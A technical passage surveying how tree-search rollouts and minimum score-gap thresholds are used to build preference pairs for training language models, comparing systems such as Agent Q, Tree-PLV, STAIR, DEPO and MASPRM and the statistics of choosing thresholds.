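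In experiments, the search did better than these bounds but still needed many rollouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on artificial two-player games with $B$ moves per position and $D$ moves per game, and the number of rollouts needed to find the right move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$. If the same growth held for a language model with five candidates per step and ten steps per solution, the search would need about 3,000 rollouts.

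Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the original proof assumes a form of independence between successive results, which fails because each result depends on what the search has already learned further down the tree. They prove convergence for a different bonus, proportional to $N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,a)^{1/2}$, which replaces the logarithm with a power of the parent's visit count. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites the same objection. PUCT, the rule that many language-model pipelines use, also uses a power instead of the logarithm.

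Even a search that eventually converges can take an extremely long time, as Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed with a chain of decisions in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. In a version with ten decisions, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to zero at the tenth, but continuing through all ten gives 1. Until the search reaches the end, everything it finds by continuing is worse than stopping at once, so it spends nearly all its visits on the early exits.

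Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to AlphaGo's selection rule. They show that for a chain of $D$ decisions, this rule needs at least $2^{2^{D-O(\log D)}}$ rollouts to find the best reward, while trying every path would take only about $2^D$. The $O(\log D)$ term grows no faster than the logarithm of $D$. The lower bound for UCB1 grows even faster than the one for AlphaGo's rule.

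These errors can occur because the UCB1 score is not a true upper limit on a step's value when the rewards below the step come from a changing selection of leaves. Coquelin and Munos propose a bonus large enough to restore the limit. With this bonus, however, the search samples almost uniformly near the root for a period that grows exponentially with depth, even when one branch is plainly better.

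The chain is a deliberately bad case. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such results do not explain why the search plays Go well with a limited number of rollouts. For training pairs, the worst case therefore matters less than how often real tasks resemble the chain. A mathematics problem could plausibly resemble it if one approach succeeds only after several difficult steps and until then scores below a routine method that sometimes works.

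### Branches chosen by their own score

In SIPO, Fu and colleagues measured a bias that arises when a search chooses which branches to expand. After ten initial attempts at a question, their search ranks the text segments generated so far by surprisal, which is higher for text to which the policy assigned lower probability, with a penalty for existing siblings. It then returns to the context before each of the six highest-ranked segments and samples a new continuation. The old and new branches start from the same context, but the search selected only the old one for its surprisal.

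On scores standardised within each tree, the selected branches averaged 0.0756 lower than their fresh siblings, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0961 to −0.0555. Two fresh siblings differed by only −0.0008, with an interval of −0.0027 to 0.0010. The second figure comes from different trees and a different configuration, because the first run sampled only one fresh sibling at a time. On the original scale, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the selected branches scored 0.078 lower across 1,536 pairs. In these trees, text to which the policy assigned low probability tended to lead to wrong answers.

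In one recorded case, a difference of a few words in a search query led to a score gap of 1, the largest possible, between two sibling branches. The question was where in Brooklyn the drummer Peter Criss grew up. The selected branch searched for "Brooklyn - Peter Criss", retrieved a page about a crime film and answered Brownsville. One fresh branch searched for "Brooklyn section Brooklyn, Peter Criss", retrieved his biography and correctly answered Williamsburg. A second fresh branch answered Park Slope.

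SIPO's correction estimates how far selection has shifted a branch's value and subtracts that amount. For the branch ranked $r$ among $n$ candidates, the expected shift is

$$a\,h(r,n), \qquad h(r,n) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-r+0.625}{n+0.25}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The function $h$ approximates how many standard deviations above average the $r$-th highest score should be. With 25 candidates, it is 1.96 for the first and 0.76 for the sixth. The slope $a$ is the average change in outcome when the selection score rises by one standard deviation. SIPO estimates it from all candidates in the previous training batch, including those it did not select. Here the slope was negative, so subtracting the shift raised the selected branches' values.

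The formula predicted an average shift of −0.105, compared with the observed −0.078. For the top-ranked branches, it predicted −0.170, compared with −0.111. It predicts the right direction but tends to overcorrect, most clearly when there are 21 to 30 candidates.

SIPO combines the correction with two other changes. It rescales the surprisal scores so that the sibling penalty keeps the same relative weight throughout training, and it samples two fresh siblings at each of three branch points instead of one at each of six. Fu and colleagues compared the full method with AT²PO, the tree-based method it builds on, by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. Multi-hop questions require facts from several pages.

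| Model | Multi-hop, AT²PO | Multi-hop, SIPO | Single-hop, AT²PO | Single-hop, SIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.81 | 50.26 | 56.44 | 56.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.15 | 51.46 | 58.82 | 59.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.83 | 46.58 | 56.34 | 57.52 |

These gains do not show how much the correction contributed. In separate multi-hop tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the correction alone raised accuracy by 0.38 points from a baseline of 42.98%. Added to the other two changes, it raised accuracy by 1.80 points. Each configuration was trained only once, and the reported score comes from the checkpoint selected for scoring highest on the evaluation questions. Fu and colleagues say that a causal link between the bias and the accuracy gains has not been established.

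SIPO also differs from the pipelines that use a margin filter because it selects branches by surprisal and builds no preference pairs. It trains by policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each step according to its estimated value. The same asymmetry could still affect a preference pair that matches an older, selected step with a newly sampled sibling. If the search selected the older step for its high value estimate, the bias would probably be upward, because some of those estimates are high by chance.

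### Errors that more search does not remove

Even a complete search would measure only whether a step leads to a right answer. A wrong step can still lead to one, because the policy may notice an arithmetic slip two lines later and fix it. If that step and a correct sibling both succeed 90% of the time, their true score gap is zero, and no number of rollouts will show which one contains the mistake. More rollouts also won't raise the score of a correct step from which the policy can't reach the right answer.

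Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much this matters for verifiers. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with a large language model as judge, and trained a verifier on each set of labels. They trained a third on an existing set of 264,000 human-labelled samples. They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none, and on picking the best of eight answers.

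| Source of labels | ProcessBench, grade-school problems (F1) | ProcessBench, hardest problems (F1) | ProcessBench, average (F1) | Best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. Rollout labels gave the best verifier for easy problems and by far the worst for hard ones, where the policy is less able to complete a correct line of reasoning. Their verifier was also slightly better than the other two at picking answers, which is consistent with what rollout labels measure, but none of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A rollout score may be a reasonable target for preference pairs meant to produce more right answers, but if the aim is sound reasoning, the score can be precise and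 still favour the wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% remained, and a verifier trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A margin filter can't check rollouts against a judge in this way, because both scores in a pair come from rollouts.

*SCAN* compared rollout labels from four models, with eight rollouts per step, with human labels on 3,400 solutions. The rollout labels tended to place the error too early on problems the model rarely solved. A stronger model's labels placed errors too late mainly on problems it usually solved, which fits its greater ability to repair mistakes. *GenPRM* (2025) also reports that rollouts often fail from correct steps on hard problems, and it adjusts the number of rollouts to the estimated difficulty.

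To correct for this, SCAN divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. In a preference pipeline, this would also change the gaps between siblings. For a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, siblings at 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.50, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25. Siblings at 0.6 and 0.5 both become 1, so the gap disappears. A threshold chosen for the original scores would no longer select the same pairs.

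Researchers also disagree about labelling a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) adopts this rule, and Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more successes made their verifiers worse. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, however, found such labels harmful when they rest on only one or two successes. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues relabelled the doubtful steps as wrong, which penalises correct but difficult steps, while the multimodal paper's method favours training solutions whose positive steps have higher success rates.

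A final source of error is the scoring program. When a language model scores unfinished attempts, more search repeats its mistakes. Shah and colleagues bound the error by $\delta\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the scores at the leaves and $\delta$ is a factor below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. Increasing the number of rollouts, $n$, shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

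In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) saw the effect in agents that build machine-learning models through 20 or more tool calls. As the attempts grew longer, the language model scored them inconsistently, and the search favoured failed branches over successful ones. They replaced its scores with fixed checks, such as whether any missing values remained in the data. A second method, which also split the task into subtasks and limited the tools available in each, raised the median result by 9.93 percentile points over the search with language-model scores. That figure includes the benefit of the simpler subtasks, so it does not measure the scoring error alone.

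## How existing systems apply a minimum gap

A minimum gap is one of several rules that decide which pairs are used for training, and its effect depends on the others. A builder chooses what to compare, then which score to measure the gap on, then what other conditions a pair must meet, and finally how many pairs to take from each tree. Five systems from 2024 and 2025 make these choices differently. None of their papers reports setting the threshold by calculating how large the errors in the scores are likely to be.

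### What the system compares

The simplest method measures the score gap between sibling actions and trains on those same siblings. Agent Q, a web agent built by Putta and colleagues, does this by comparing every pair of candidate actions at each node of the tree and keeping the pairs whose gap passes the threshold. Each action includes a written thought, a browser command and an explanation of the command, and the loss covers all three. Two siblings can therefore contain the same command and differ only in wording, and the label then favours one wording over the other.

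He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, measure the gap between siblings but train on complete solutions. Their system, Tree-PLV, produces a verifier that picks the best of many candidate answers. When two sibling steps differ by enough, Tree-PLV extends the better one with a continuation that reached the right answer and the worse one with a continuation that reached a wrong answer. The loss then compares the two solutions at every step from the point where they part:

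$$-\sum_{i=d}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}_{1:i}) - r(x,y^{-}_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the first step at which the solutions differ, $y_{1:i}$ is a solution up to step $i$, and $r$ is the verifier's score. The first comparison relies entirely on the siblings' value estimates. By the last comparison, the label relies on a known right answer and a known wrong answer, so ranking the siblings in the wrong order mislabels only part of the pair.

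In one of the paper's example pairs, the rejected step is a true statement. A bakery makes 12 pies an hour, cuts each into three pieces that sell for $4 each, and spends $0.50 on each pie. Both solutions begin by working out that there are 36 pieces. The chosen solution then multiplies 36 by $4 and goes on to the correct profit of $138. The rejected solution next states that the bakery can make 36 pieces in an hour, then makes an error in the following step and ends at $18. The verifier learns to give the true statement a lower score because rollouts from it succeeded less often.

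*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of comparison to train a language model to reason about whether a request is harmful before answering. It trains the policy on pairs of sibling reasoning steps. A verifier trained on the same trees uses pairs of partial answers of equal length that need not share a parent, so the gap can reflect differences in earlier steps as well as in the latest one. It also adds some pairs of complete answers.

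Agent Q and STAIR both did modestly better when trained on sibling pairs than on complete attempts. On the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, Agent Q succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on complete attempts, and 75.2% after training on sibling pairs scored by search outcomes alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop whose tasks take about half as many steps, the full sibling method added only 0.9 percentage points. STAIR's test took both kinds of data from the same trees, in equal amounts and with similar filters. A model trained on sibling steps scored 0.696 on StrongReject, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get round safety training, compared with 0.666 for one trained on complete answers.

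*DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels attempts individually instead of pairing them. It searches with a large model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses the resulting attempts to train smaller agents to finish tasks in fewer steps and with less text. Its training method extends KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each attempt. The minimum gap is then a range of rewards between the desirable and undesirable attempts in which no attempt is labeled.

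DEPO's general rule leaves a gap between the rewards of desirable and undesirable attempts, but its settings apply that gap in only one of the two training environments. In WebShop, desirable attempts have a reward of exactly 1 and undesirable ones have rewards from 0.7 up to 0.9, so attempts between 0.9 and 1 are excluded. In BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows commands such as "pick up the key", desirable attempts start at 0.9, where the undesirable range stops. Rewards of 0.89 and 0.90 therefore get opposite labels, and any gap has to come from another condition.

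### Which score the gap uses

Agent Q measures the gap on a mixture of two scores:

$$Q = \alpha\,\tilde{Q} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}$$

The first score, $\tilde{Q}$, is the search average. The second, $\hat{Q}$, comes from a language model's ranking of the candidate actions. This model starts as a copy of the one that proposes the actions, and it ranks them by repeatedly picking the most useful one remaining. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two scores. Putta and colleagues added the ranking because a website gives no reward until the task ends, so the search has little to guide it before then.

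The paper gives no value for $\alpha$ or the threshold, and no formula for turning a rank into a number. As an invented example, suppose five candidates receive ranking values of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 from first to last, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.2.

| Search values of the two actions | Ranking values | Mixed scores | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | Kept, first action chosen |
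| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.00 | Discarded |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.25 | Kept, second action chosen |

In the first row, the two actions have equal search values, and the pair passes on the ranking alone. With these settings, any such pair passes if its actions are at least two places apart in the ranking. In the second row, the ranking cancels a search gap of 0.50, and in the third it reverses the label.

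Mixing also changes how the threshold filters out chance differences. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 halves the random error that rollouts add to the gap, but it also halves the contribution of any real difference in success rate. The ranking adds its own errors, which more rollouts do not reduce. On OpenTable, even the search average depends on a model's judgement, because GPT-4-V, which can read screenshots, decided whether each booking had succeeded.

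The mixture improved Agent Q, whose success rate on OpenTable was 81.7% with the full method and 75.2% without the ranking. Removing the ranking changed the labels as well as which pairs passed the threshold, and Putta and colleagues report no test of the threshold itself.

He et al. found that self-evaluation worked less well in mathematics. They built a second set of pairs from a Monte Carlo tree search whose scores included the model's evaluation of its own steps, and the resulting verifier was clearly worse than Tree-PLV. Their test also changed the search method, so the scores may not explain the whole difference. The two findings could both be true, because grade-school problems take few steps and have answers that a program can check, so rollouts give useful scores without self-evaluation.

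Tree-PLV's score is the simplest of the five. It is the share of eight rollouts from a candidate step that reach the right answer, and the search expands the step with the highest score. All siblings get the same number of rollouts, and each rollout starts afresh from its step, which avoids both the uneven visits and the shared later steps of an ordinary tree search. The threshold of 0.375 means that the better step needs at least three more successes out of eight. If two steps both have a true success rate of 0.5, their scores still differ by at least that much 21% of the time.

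STAIR's threshold applies to a different scale. The model rates its own finished answers for helpfulness, $H$, and safety, $S$, with both scores between −1 and 1, and the search averages the combined reward

$$R = S\cdot H + 2S.$$

Zhang and colleagues chose this formula so that every safe answer outscores every unsafe one, and so that helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one. If a safe answer has $S = 1$ and an unsafe one has $S = -1$, safe answers score from 1 to 3 and unsafe ones from −3 to −1. One unsafe rollout can therefore change a step's average substantially. If a step has four safe rollouts worth 2 each, and its sibling has three of those and one unsafe rollout worth −2, their averages are 2 and 1, a gap of 1. With pass/fail scoring, a single different result in four would produce a gap of only 0.25, so a threshold copied from Tree-PLV would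 filter out very few pairs here.

### What else a pair must satisfy

Agent Q requires the search to have explored both actions in a pair. It starts every search value at zero, so without this requirement an untried action would have the same score as one that had always failed, and any sibling with a few successes could be paired against it.

After 200 search iterations, with up to four children per node, STAIR runs a rollout from every node the search has not yet visited. This gives every step a score, but for many steps that score comes from a single rollout. The published conditions for selecting pairs do not include a minimum visit count, so a step can enter a pair with a score based on one answer.

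Tree-PLV requires the chosen side of each pair to end in a right answer and the rejected side to end in a wrong one. This condition excludes no pair that has passed the threshold, because a lead of three successes in eight rollouts means that the better step has at least three successes and the worse step at least three failures. The condition does make the contrast in the training text sharper than the contrast in the scores, since a rejected step that succeeded in five of its eight rollouts appears in training only with a failure.

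STAIR also requires the chosen step's value to exceed a floor, however wide the gap. Suppose two sibling steps both lead to unsafe answers to a harmful request, and their values are −1.2 and −2.8. The gap of 1.6 is wide, but the first step scores higher only because the harmful answers it leads to are less useful. Training on this pair would teach the model to prefer one unsafe line of reasoning to another, and a floor of zero would exclude it.

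A floor can remove useful pairs on hard problems. If scores are success rates, a floor of 0.5 would discard a pair in which one step succeeds 40% of the time and its sibling never does, although that may be the most useful comparison in the tree. A floor also gives little protection against chance, since the higher of two noisy scores is more likely than usual to be an overestimate. STAIR applies the floor only to pairs for the policy. It selects verifier data by the gap alone, which makes sense because a verifier also has to rank poor options against each other.

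DEPO discards every attempt with a reward below 0.7, on the grounds that such attempts are of poor quality and have limited training value. This floor applies to both labels, so even "undesirable" attempts are fairly good, and the agent gets no examples of outright failure at this stage.

DEPO then filters by length, keeping desirable attempts of fewer than seven steps and undesirable ones of more than seven. In BabyAI, where the reward bands touch, this filter separates the two groups. A language model also rewrites the agent's thoughts, and Chen and colleagues ensure that the desirable attempts have fewer tokens per step. The groups thus differ in reward, number of steps and style. That suits a method meant to produce brief agents, but the results provide little evidence about the reward bands, because none of the paper's comparisons vary them.

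*MASPRM*, the verifier for teams of agents, has no minimum gap but removes duplicate actions before it forms pairs. It standardises the text of the actions under each node and keeps one copy of each. Two actions that differ only in formatting should have nearly the same true value, so any gap between their scores is mostly chance. With few visits, that gap can be wide enough to pass a threshold. Removing duplicates this way does not catch actions that express the same idea in different words.

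### How many pairs each tree supplies

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of siblings. Five siblings form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and many of these pairs reuse the same scores. If one sibling's score is too high by chance, that sibling may be the chosen step in several pairs, all with the same error.

Agent Q trains on every pair of siblings that passes the conditions. After applying their threshold, He et al. obtained about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K problems, or roughly 17 per problem, and about 120,000 pairs from 6,000 problems in CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The verifier trained on the GSM8K pairs picked a right answer for 82.8% of GSM8K test problems when choosing among 64 solutions from Mistral-7B, compared with 67.6% for a majority vote. Math-Shepherd, a verifier that learns from right-or-wrong labels on each step, scored 74.9%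 with more than four times as much training data.

*MASPRM* caps pairs at eight per tree to avoid this growth and the near-duplicates that come with it. At each node, the pipeline pairs up to four of the highest-valued children with up to four of the lowest. Its searches create at most three children per node, so the limits of four are never reached. Three children split into two groups give at most two pairs per node, so only the cap per tree restricts the number of pairs. For GSM8K, it allows at most 56,800 pairs from 7,100 problems.

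A threshold does not stop a few large trees from dominating the training set, because a problem whose siblings' scores vary widely can supply dozens of pairs with large gaps while an easier one supplies none. A cap prevents this, but it does not improve the quality of the remaining pairs.

For STAIR, Zhang and colleagues adjusted both the minimum gap and the floor until they had a certain amount of training data, and they do not publish the resulting values. This is practical when a training run needs a fixed number of samples, but the thresholds then depend on how many wide gaps the search produces, so they may change from one training round to the next.

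| System | What it compares | Score | Minimum gap | Other conditions | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Q | Sibling actions | Search average mixed with a model's ranking | Yes, value not published | Search has tried both actions | Every pair that passes |
| Tree-PLV | Complete solutions that part at sibling steps | Share of 8 rollouts that succeed | 0.375 | Chosen solution ends right, rejected one ends wrong | About 17 pairs per GSM8K problem |
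| STAIR, policy data | Sibling reasoning steps | Average of a combined safety and helpfulness reward | Yes, value not published | Chosen step's value above a floor | Set in advance, with thresholds adjusted to match |
| DEPO | Complete attempts with individual labels | Final reward, 0 to 1 | WebShop omits 0.9 to just under 1; none in BabyAI | Reward of at least 0.7; limits on number of steps | 3,134 attempts in WebShop, 983 in BabyAI |
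| *MASPRM* | Sibling messages from agents | Search average, −1 to 1 | None, but no ties | No duplicate actions | At most 8 pairs per tree |

### Noise or contrast

Developers require a gap to reduce the risk of ranking a pair in the wrong order. Some also argue that a model learns more easily from options that clearly differ, even if every label is right.

Of these groups, only He and colleagues mention noise to explain their margin. They write that a larger margin leaves more pairs with noticeable differences, which reduces noise and improves the verifier, so contrast is also part of their explanation. They are also the only group to report testing several thresholds. They argue that training on preferences is robust to noisy labels as long as the order of the steps stays consistent. This is reasonable for wide gaps, where an error of one or two rollouts leaves the order unchanged, but not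 for close pairs, where the same error can change it.

Zhang and colleagues set STAIR's two limits so that the two options differ significantly and the chosen one is good enough. Chen and colleagues want a clearer separation between DEPO's groups so that the agent can learn consistent preferences. They are very unlikely to be guarding against noise in search averages, because they label each attempt by the reward it actually earned instead of estimating its value from a few rollouts.

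Putta and colleagues give no explicit reason for Agent Q's threshold, and the theorem that guides their pair construction does not supply one. It states that if one action is preferred over another with probability $\sigma(Q_w - Q_l)$, DPO leads to the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Under that rule, two actions with a gap of 0.25 would get the "wrong" label 44% of the time, and the model would learn from those reversals that the actions are close in value. Agent Q departs from this assumption by either discarding the pair or always marking the higher-scoring action as chosen.

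The reason for a threshold matters when the search budget changes. If the threshold guards against noise, a builder who doubles the number of rollouts can lower it and keep more pairs at the same risk of ranking a pair in the wrong order. If it is there to provide contrast, extra rollouts are no reason to lower it. A threshold chosen to yield a fixed amount of data, as in STAIR, may even rise when the search budget falls. Fewer rollouts make scores noisier and produce more wide gaps by chance, so a builder can raise the threshold and still collect enough pairs, even though those pairs may be less reliable.

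## Choosing the threshold for a given search budget

A threshold of 0.375 is stricter when each score comes from more rollouts. He et al. use it in Tree-PLV, which scores each step from eight rollouts. If rollouts from both steps succeed half the time, the threshold equals 1.5 standard errors of the gap between their scores. It would be about one standard error with four rollouts per step and three with 32.

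### The same threshold at 8 and 32 rollouts

Steps X and Y, from the earlier example, have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. With eight rollouts each and no minimum gap, 31% of the untied pairs carry an order error. A threshold of 0.375 requires a lead of at least three successes. X leads by that much 19.6% of the time and Y 4.8% of the time, so the filter keeps 24% of the pairs, and 20% of those are in the wrong order. The threshold therefore reduces the error rate by about a third but discards about three quarters of the pairs.

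The gaps that pass are also far too large. Each is at least 3.75 times the true gap of 0.1, and they average 0.45. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes both faults in comparisons of language systems that use too little data. Among differences that pass a cut-off, some have the wrong sign (Type S errors) and many exaggerate the true difference (Type M errors). *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to selecting large results, and notes that it gets worse with smaller samples and smaller true effects. This matters most for losses that include the gap, such as *ELMER*'s, because a gap that is large by chance then also makes the loss require a wide separation.

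When two steps both succeed exactly half the time, 21% of such pairs pass the threshold with eight rollouts per step. That is nearly as many as the 24% for X and Y, so the filter barely separates a small real difference from none. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) gives a similar example from conventional testing. If a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and only a 6% chance of detecting the real one, about 20% of its detections have the wrong sign.

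More rollouts change this, but the gain depends on what the builder does with the threshold.

| Rollouts per step | Threshold | Equal steps kept | X and Y kept | Order errors among kept X and Y pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| 32 | 0.375 | 0.4% | 2% | under 1% |
| 32 | 0.1875 | 17% | 29% | 5% |

The last row halves the threshold so that it is again 1.5 standard errors. X and Y are put in the wrong order a quarter as often, but almost as many equal pairs pass as before. Leaving the threshold at 0.375 removes nearly all the equal pairs, but also nearly all the pairs like X and Y.

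### Best against worst

These figures assume that the builder picks two steps before seeing their scores. Many pipelines instead pair the highest-scoring sibling with the lowest-scoring one, which tends to select a step with lucky rollouts and a step with unlucky ones. Suppose five siblings all have a true success rate of 0.5 and get eight rollouts each. The expected gap between the best and worst scores is about 0.40, which is above the threshold. Pairing the best with the worst passes the threshold in 71% of such contexts, compared with 21% for a pair chosen in advance.

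Using every pair of siblings avoids this particular selection, but any of the ten pairs can then pass falsely, and on average 2.1 of them would.

A threshold measured in standard deviations of the sibling steps' own scores would not protect against rollout noise. When five steps are equally good, their scores differ only because of noise, yet the best and worst still tend to lie more than two standard deviations apart. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses these units to sample the range of reward-model scores among whole responses. It takes the responses nearest the mean and nearest one and two standard deviations on either side, adds the highest and lowest, and forms 21 kinds of pair from these seven points.

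The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. To limit the chance of any false pass among ten equal pairs to 5%, each pair's chance must be at most 0.5%. With eight rollouts per sibling, that requires a lead of six successes, or a gap of 0.75, whereas a single pair held to 5% needs a lead of five. With ten siblings, which form 45 pairs, the required lead rises to seven.

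### Choosing a difference worth detecting

Statisticians have studied the underlying problem since the 1950s under the name "ranking and selection". Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, calculated the number of observations needed from the error rate an experimenter could accept. The experimenter first chooses $\delta$, the smallest true difference worth detecting. Options that differ by less than $\delta$ fall in an "indifference zone", where either choice is acceptable.

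Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain why the zone is necessary. As two true means approach each other, the chance of choosing correctly approaches one half, so no fixed sample size can guarantee a high chance for every possible difference. Outside the zone, Bechhofer's procedure needs

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \right\rceil$$

observations per option, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observation and $h$ depends on the number of options and the error allowed. For pass/fail rollouts, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25. To rank two steps correctly 95% of the time when they differ by at least 0.1, $h$ is 1.645 and each step needs about 136 rollouts. To pick the best of five steps with the same reliability, $h$ is 2.16 and each needs about 234. The formula assumes normally distributed results, which is a fair approximation at these sizes.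 *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) supplies tables made for success rates, covering differences from 0.05 to 0.50.

With eight rollouts per step, the same calculation gives 95% accuracy in choosing the better of two steps only if their true rates differ by about 0.41 or more. This number is a value of Bechhofer's $\delta$, the true difference, though a builder could easily mistake it for a margin threshold. Bechhofer's procedure sets no minimum measured gap. It takes enough observations and then accepts the highest average, however narrow the lead. A margin filter starts from a fixed number of rollouts and discards the doubtful results. Requiring a measured gap of 0.41 does not ensure that the true gap is that wide.

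Later procedures check results as they arrive, and one of them sets a minimum measured gap that shrinks as observations accumulate. In the version that Hong and colleagues attribute to Paulson, an option wins after $n$ observations of each if its lead is at least $a/n - \lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and $\delta$. For two options, $a = \ln(1/\alpha)\,\sigma^2/(\delta-\lambda)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, no lead is large enough until each step has had 15 rollouts. The required gap is 0.42 after 32 rollouts of each step, 0.10 after 100 and zero after about 300.

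### One pair under several rules

Most searches stop long before 100 rollouts per step and visit siblings unevenly. In this invented example, step F succeeded in 9 of 12 rollouts and its sibling G in 1 of 4, so their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The last column shows the same scores with the 16 rollouts split evenly, eight per step.

| Rule | 12 and 4 visits | 8 and 8 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least 0.375 | Keep | Keep |
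| Same, with at least 8 visits each | Discard | Keep |
| Two standard errors, using the estimated rates | Keep: needs 0.50 | Keep: needs 0.43 |
| Two standard errors, using the largest possible variance | Discard: needs 0.58 | Keep: needs 0.50 |
| Hoeffding bound at 95% | Discard: needs 0.78 | Discard: needs 0.68 |
| Posterior probability of at least 0.95, flat prior | Keep: 0.953 | Keep: 0.972 |
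| Same, with a prior that favours rates near 0.5 | Discard: 0.895 | Discard: 0.915 |
| Flat prior, corrected for ten comparisons | Discard: needs 0.995 | Discard: needs 0.995 |

**A minimum visit count** is a crude guard against low scores for steps that the search abandoned after one or two unlucky rollouts. *FastMCTS* (2025) calls a step low-quality only if several simulations from it have all failed. When each branch has had only one simulation, it pairs whole branches instead, because one result isn't enough to judge a single step. Even four simulations in a row will all fail 6% of the time from a step with a 50% success rate, and 32% of the time from one with a 25% success rate.

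Visit counts can also help identify good steps. In *DyRo-MCTS* (2025), which schedules factory jobs, choosing the most-visited action worked significantly better than choosing the highest-value one. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that rare high rewards distort the averages. Someone building preference pairs could therefore reject a chosen step that has a high score but few visits.

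This arithmetic applies only if each visit is a rollout. *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (2025) applies a margin filter to all its pairs because the extent of the search limits confidence in a value. But its values come from a trained model rather than rollouts, so twelve visits in its search are not equivalent to twelve independent pass/fail results.

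**A gap scaled to the standard error** adjusts the threshold for every pair. The cautious version uses the largest possible variance:

$$|\,Q_1 - Q_2\,| \ge \frac{z}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}},$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors required. With $z = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.53 for four visits each, 0.375 for eight, 0.43 for twelve and four, and 0.19 for 32 each. Using the estimated rates instead lowers the requirement for F and G enough to reverse the decision. That version remains unreliable for scores near 0 or 1.

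**A Hoeffding bound** is the cautious limit given earlier for a single score, here extended to a gap. The inequality, in the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, uses the sum of the squared ranges of the terms. One rollout can move the gap by at most $1/n_1$ or $1/n_2$, so the squares add up to $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the measured gap then lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

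of the true one. At 95% confidence, two steps with equal visits need 27 rollouts each before a measured gap of 0.375 exceeds this distance. The distance also grows in proportion to the range of the scores, as *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014) states for a single average. On STAIR's scale, which runs from −3 to 3, it is six times as wide.

Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races*, used such bounds to choose among prediction models. They drew an interval around each model's average error and dropped a model once its best plausible error was worse than the leader's worst plausible error. Requiring the intervals to separate is stricter than bounding the gap directly. For F and G, the 95% intervals extend 0.39 and 0.68 on either side of the scores, so they would overlap even if F had always succeeded and G had always failed.

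Maron and Moore also correct for repeated checking by dividing the permitted error probability by $nm$, for $m$ options and $n$ rounds. Checking five steps after each of eight rollouts widens each interval from ±0.48 to ±0.68. In their tests with 95 candidate models, a race on a robot-control problem needed 15,637 evaluations instead of 92,340 and left six models. On a billiards problem where many models performed alike, it needed 22,095 instead of 24,605 and left 75. Sibling steps from the same policy are often alike too, so a race may spend most of its rollouts on pairs it never resolves.

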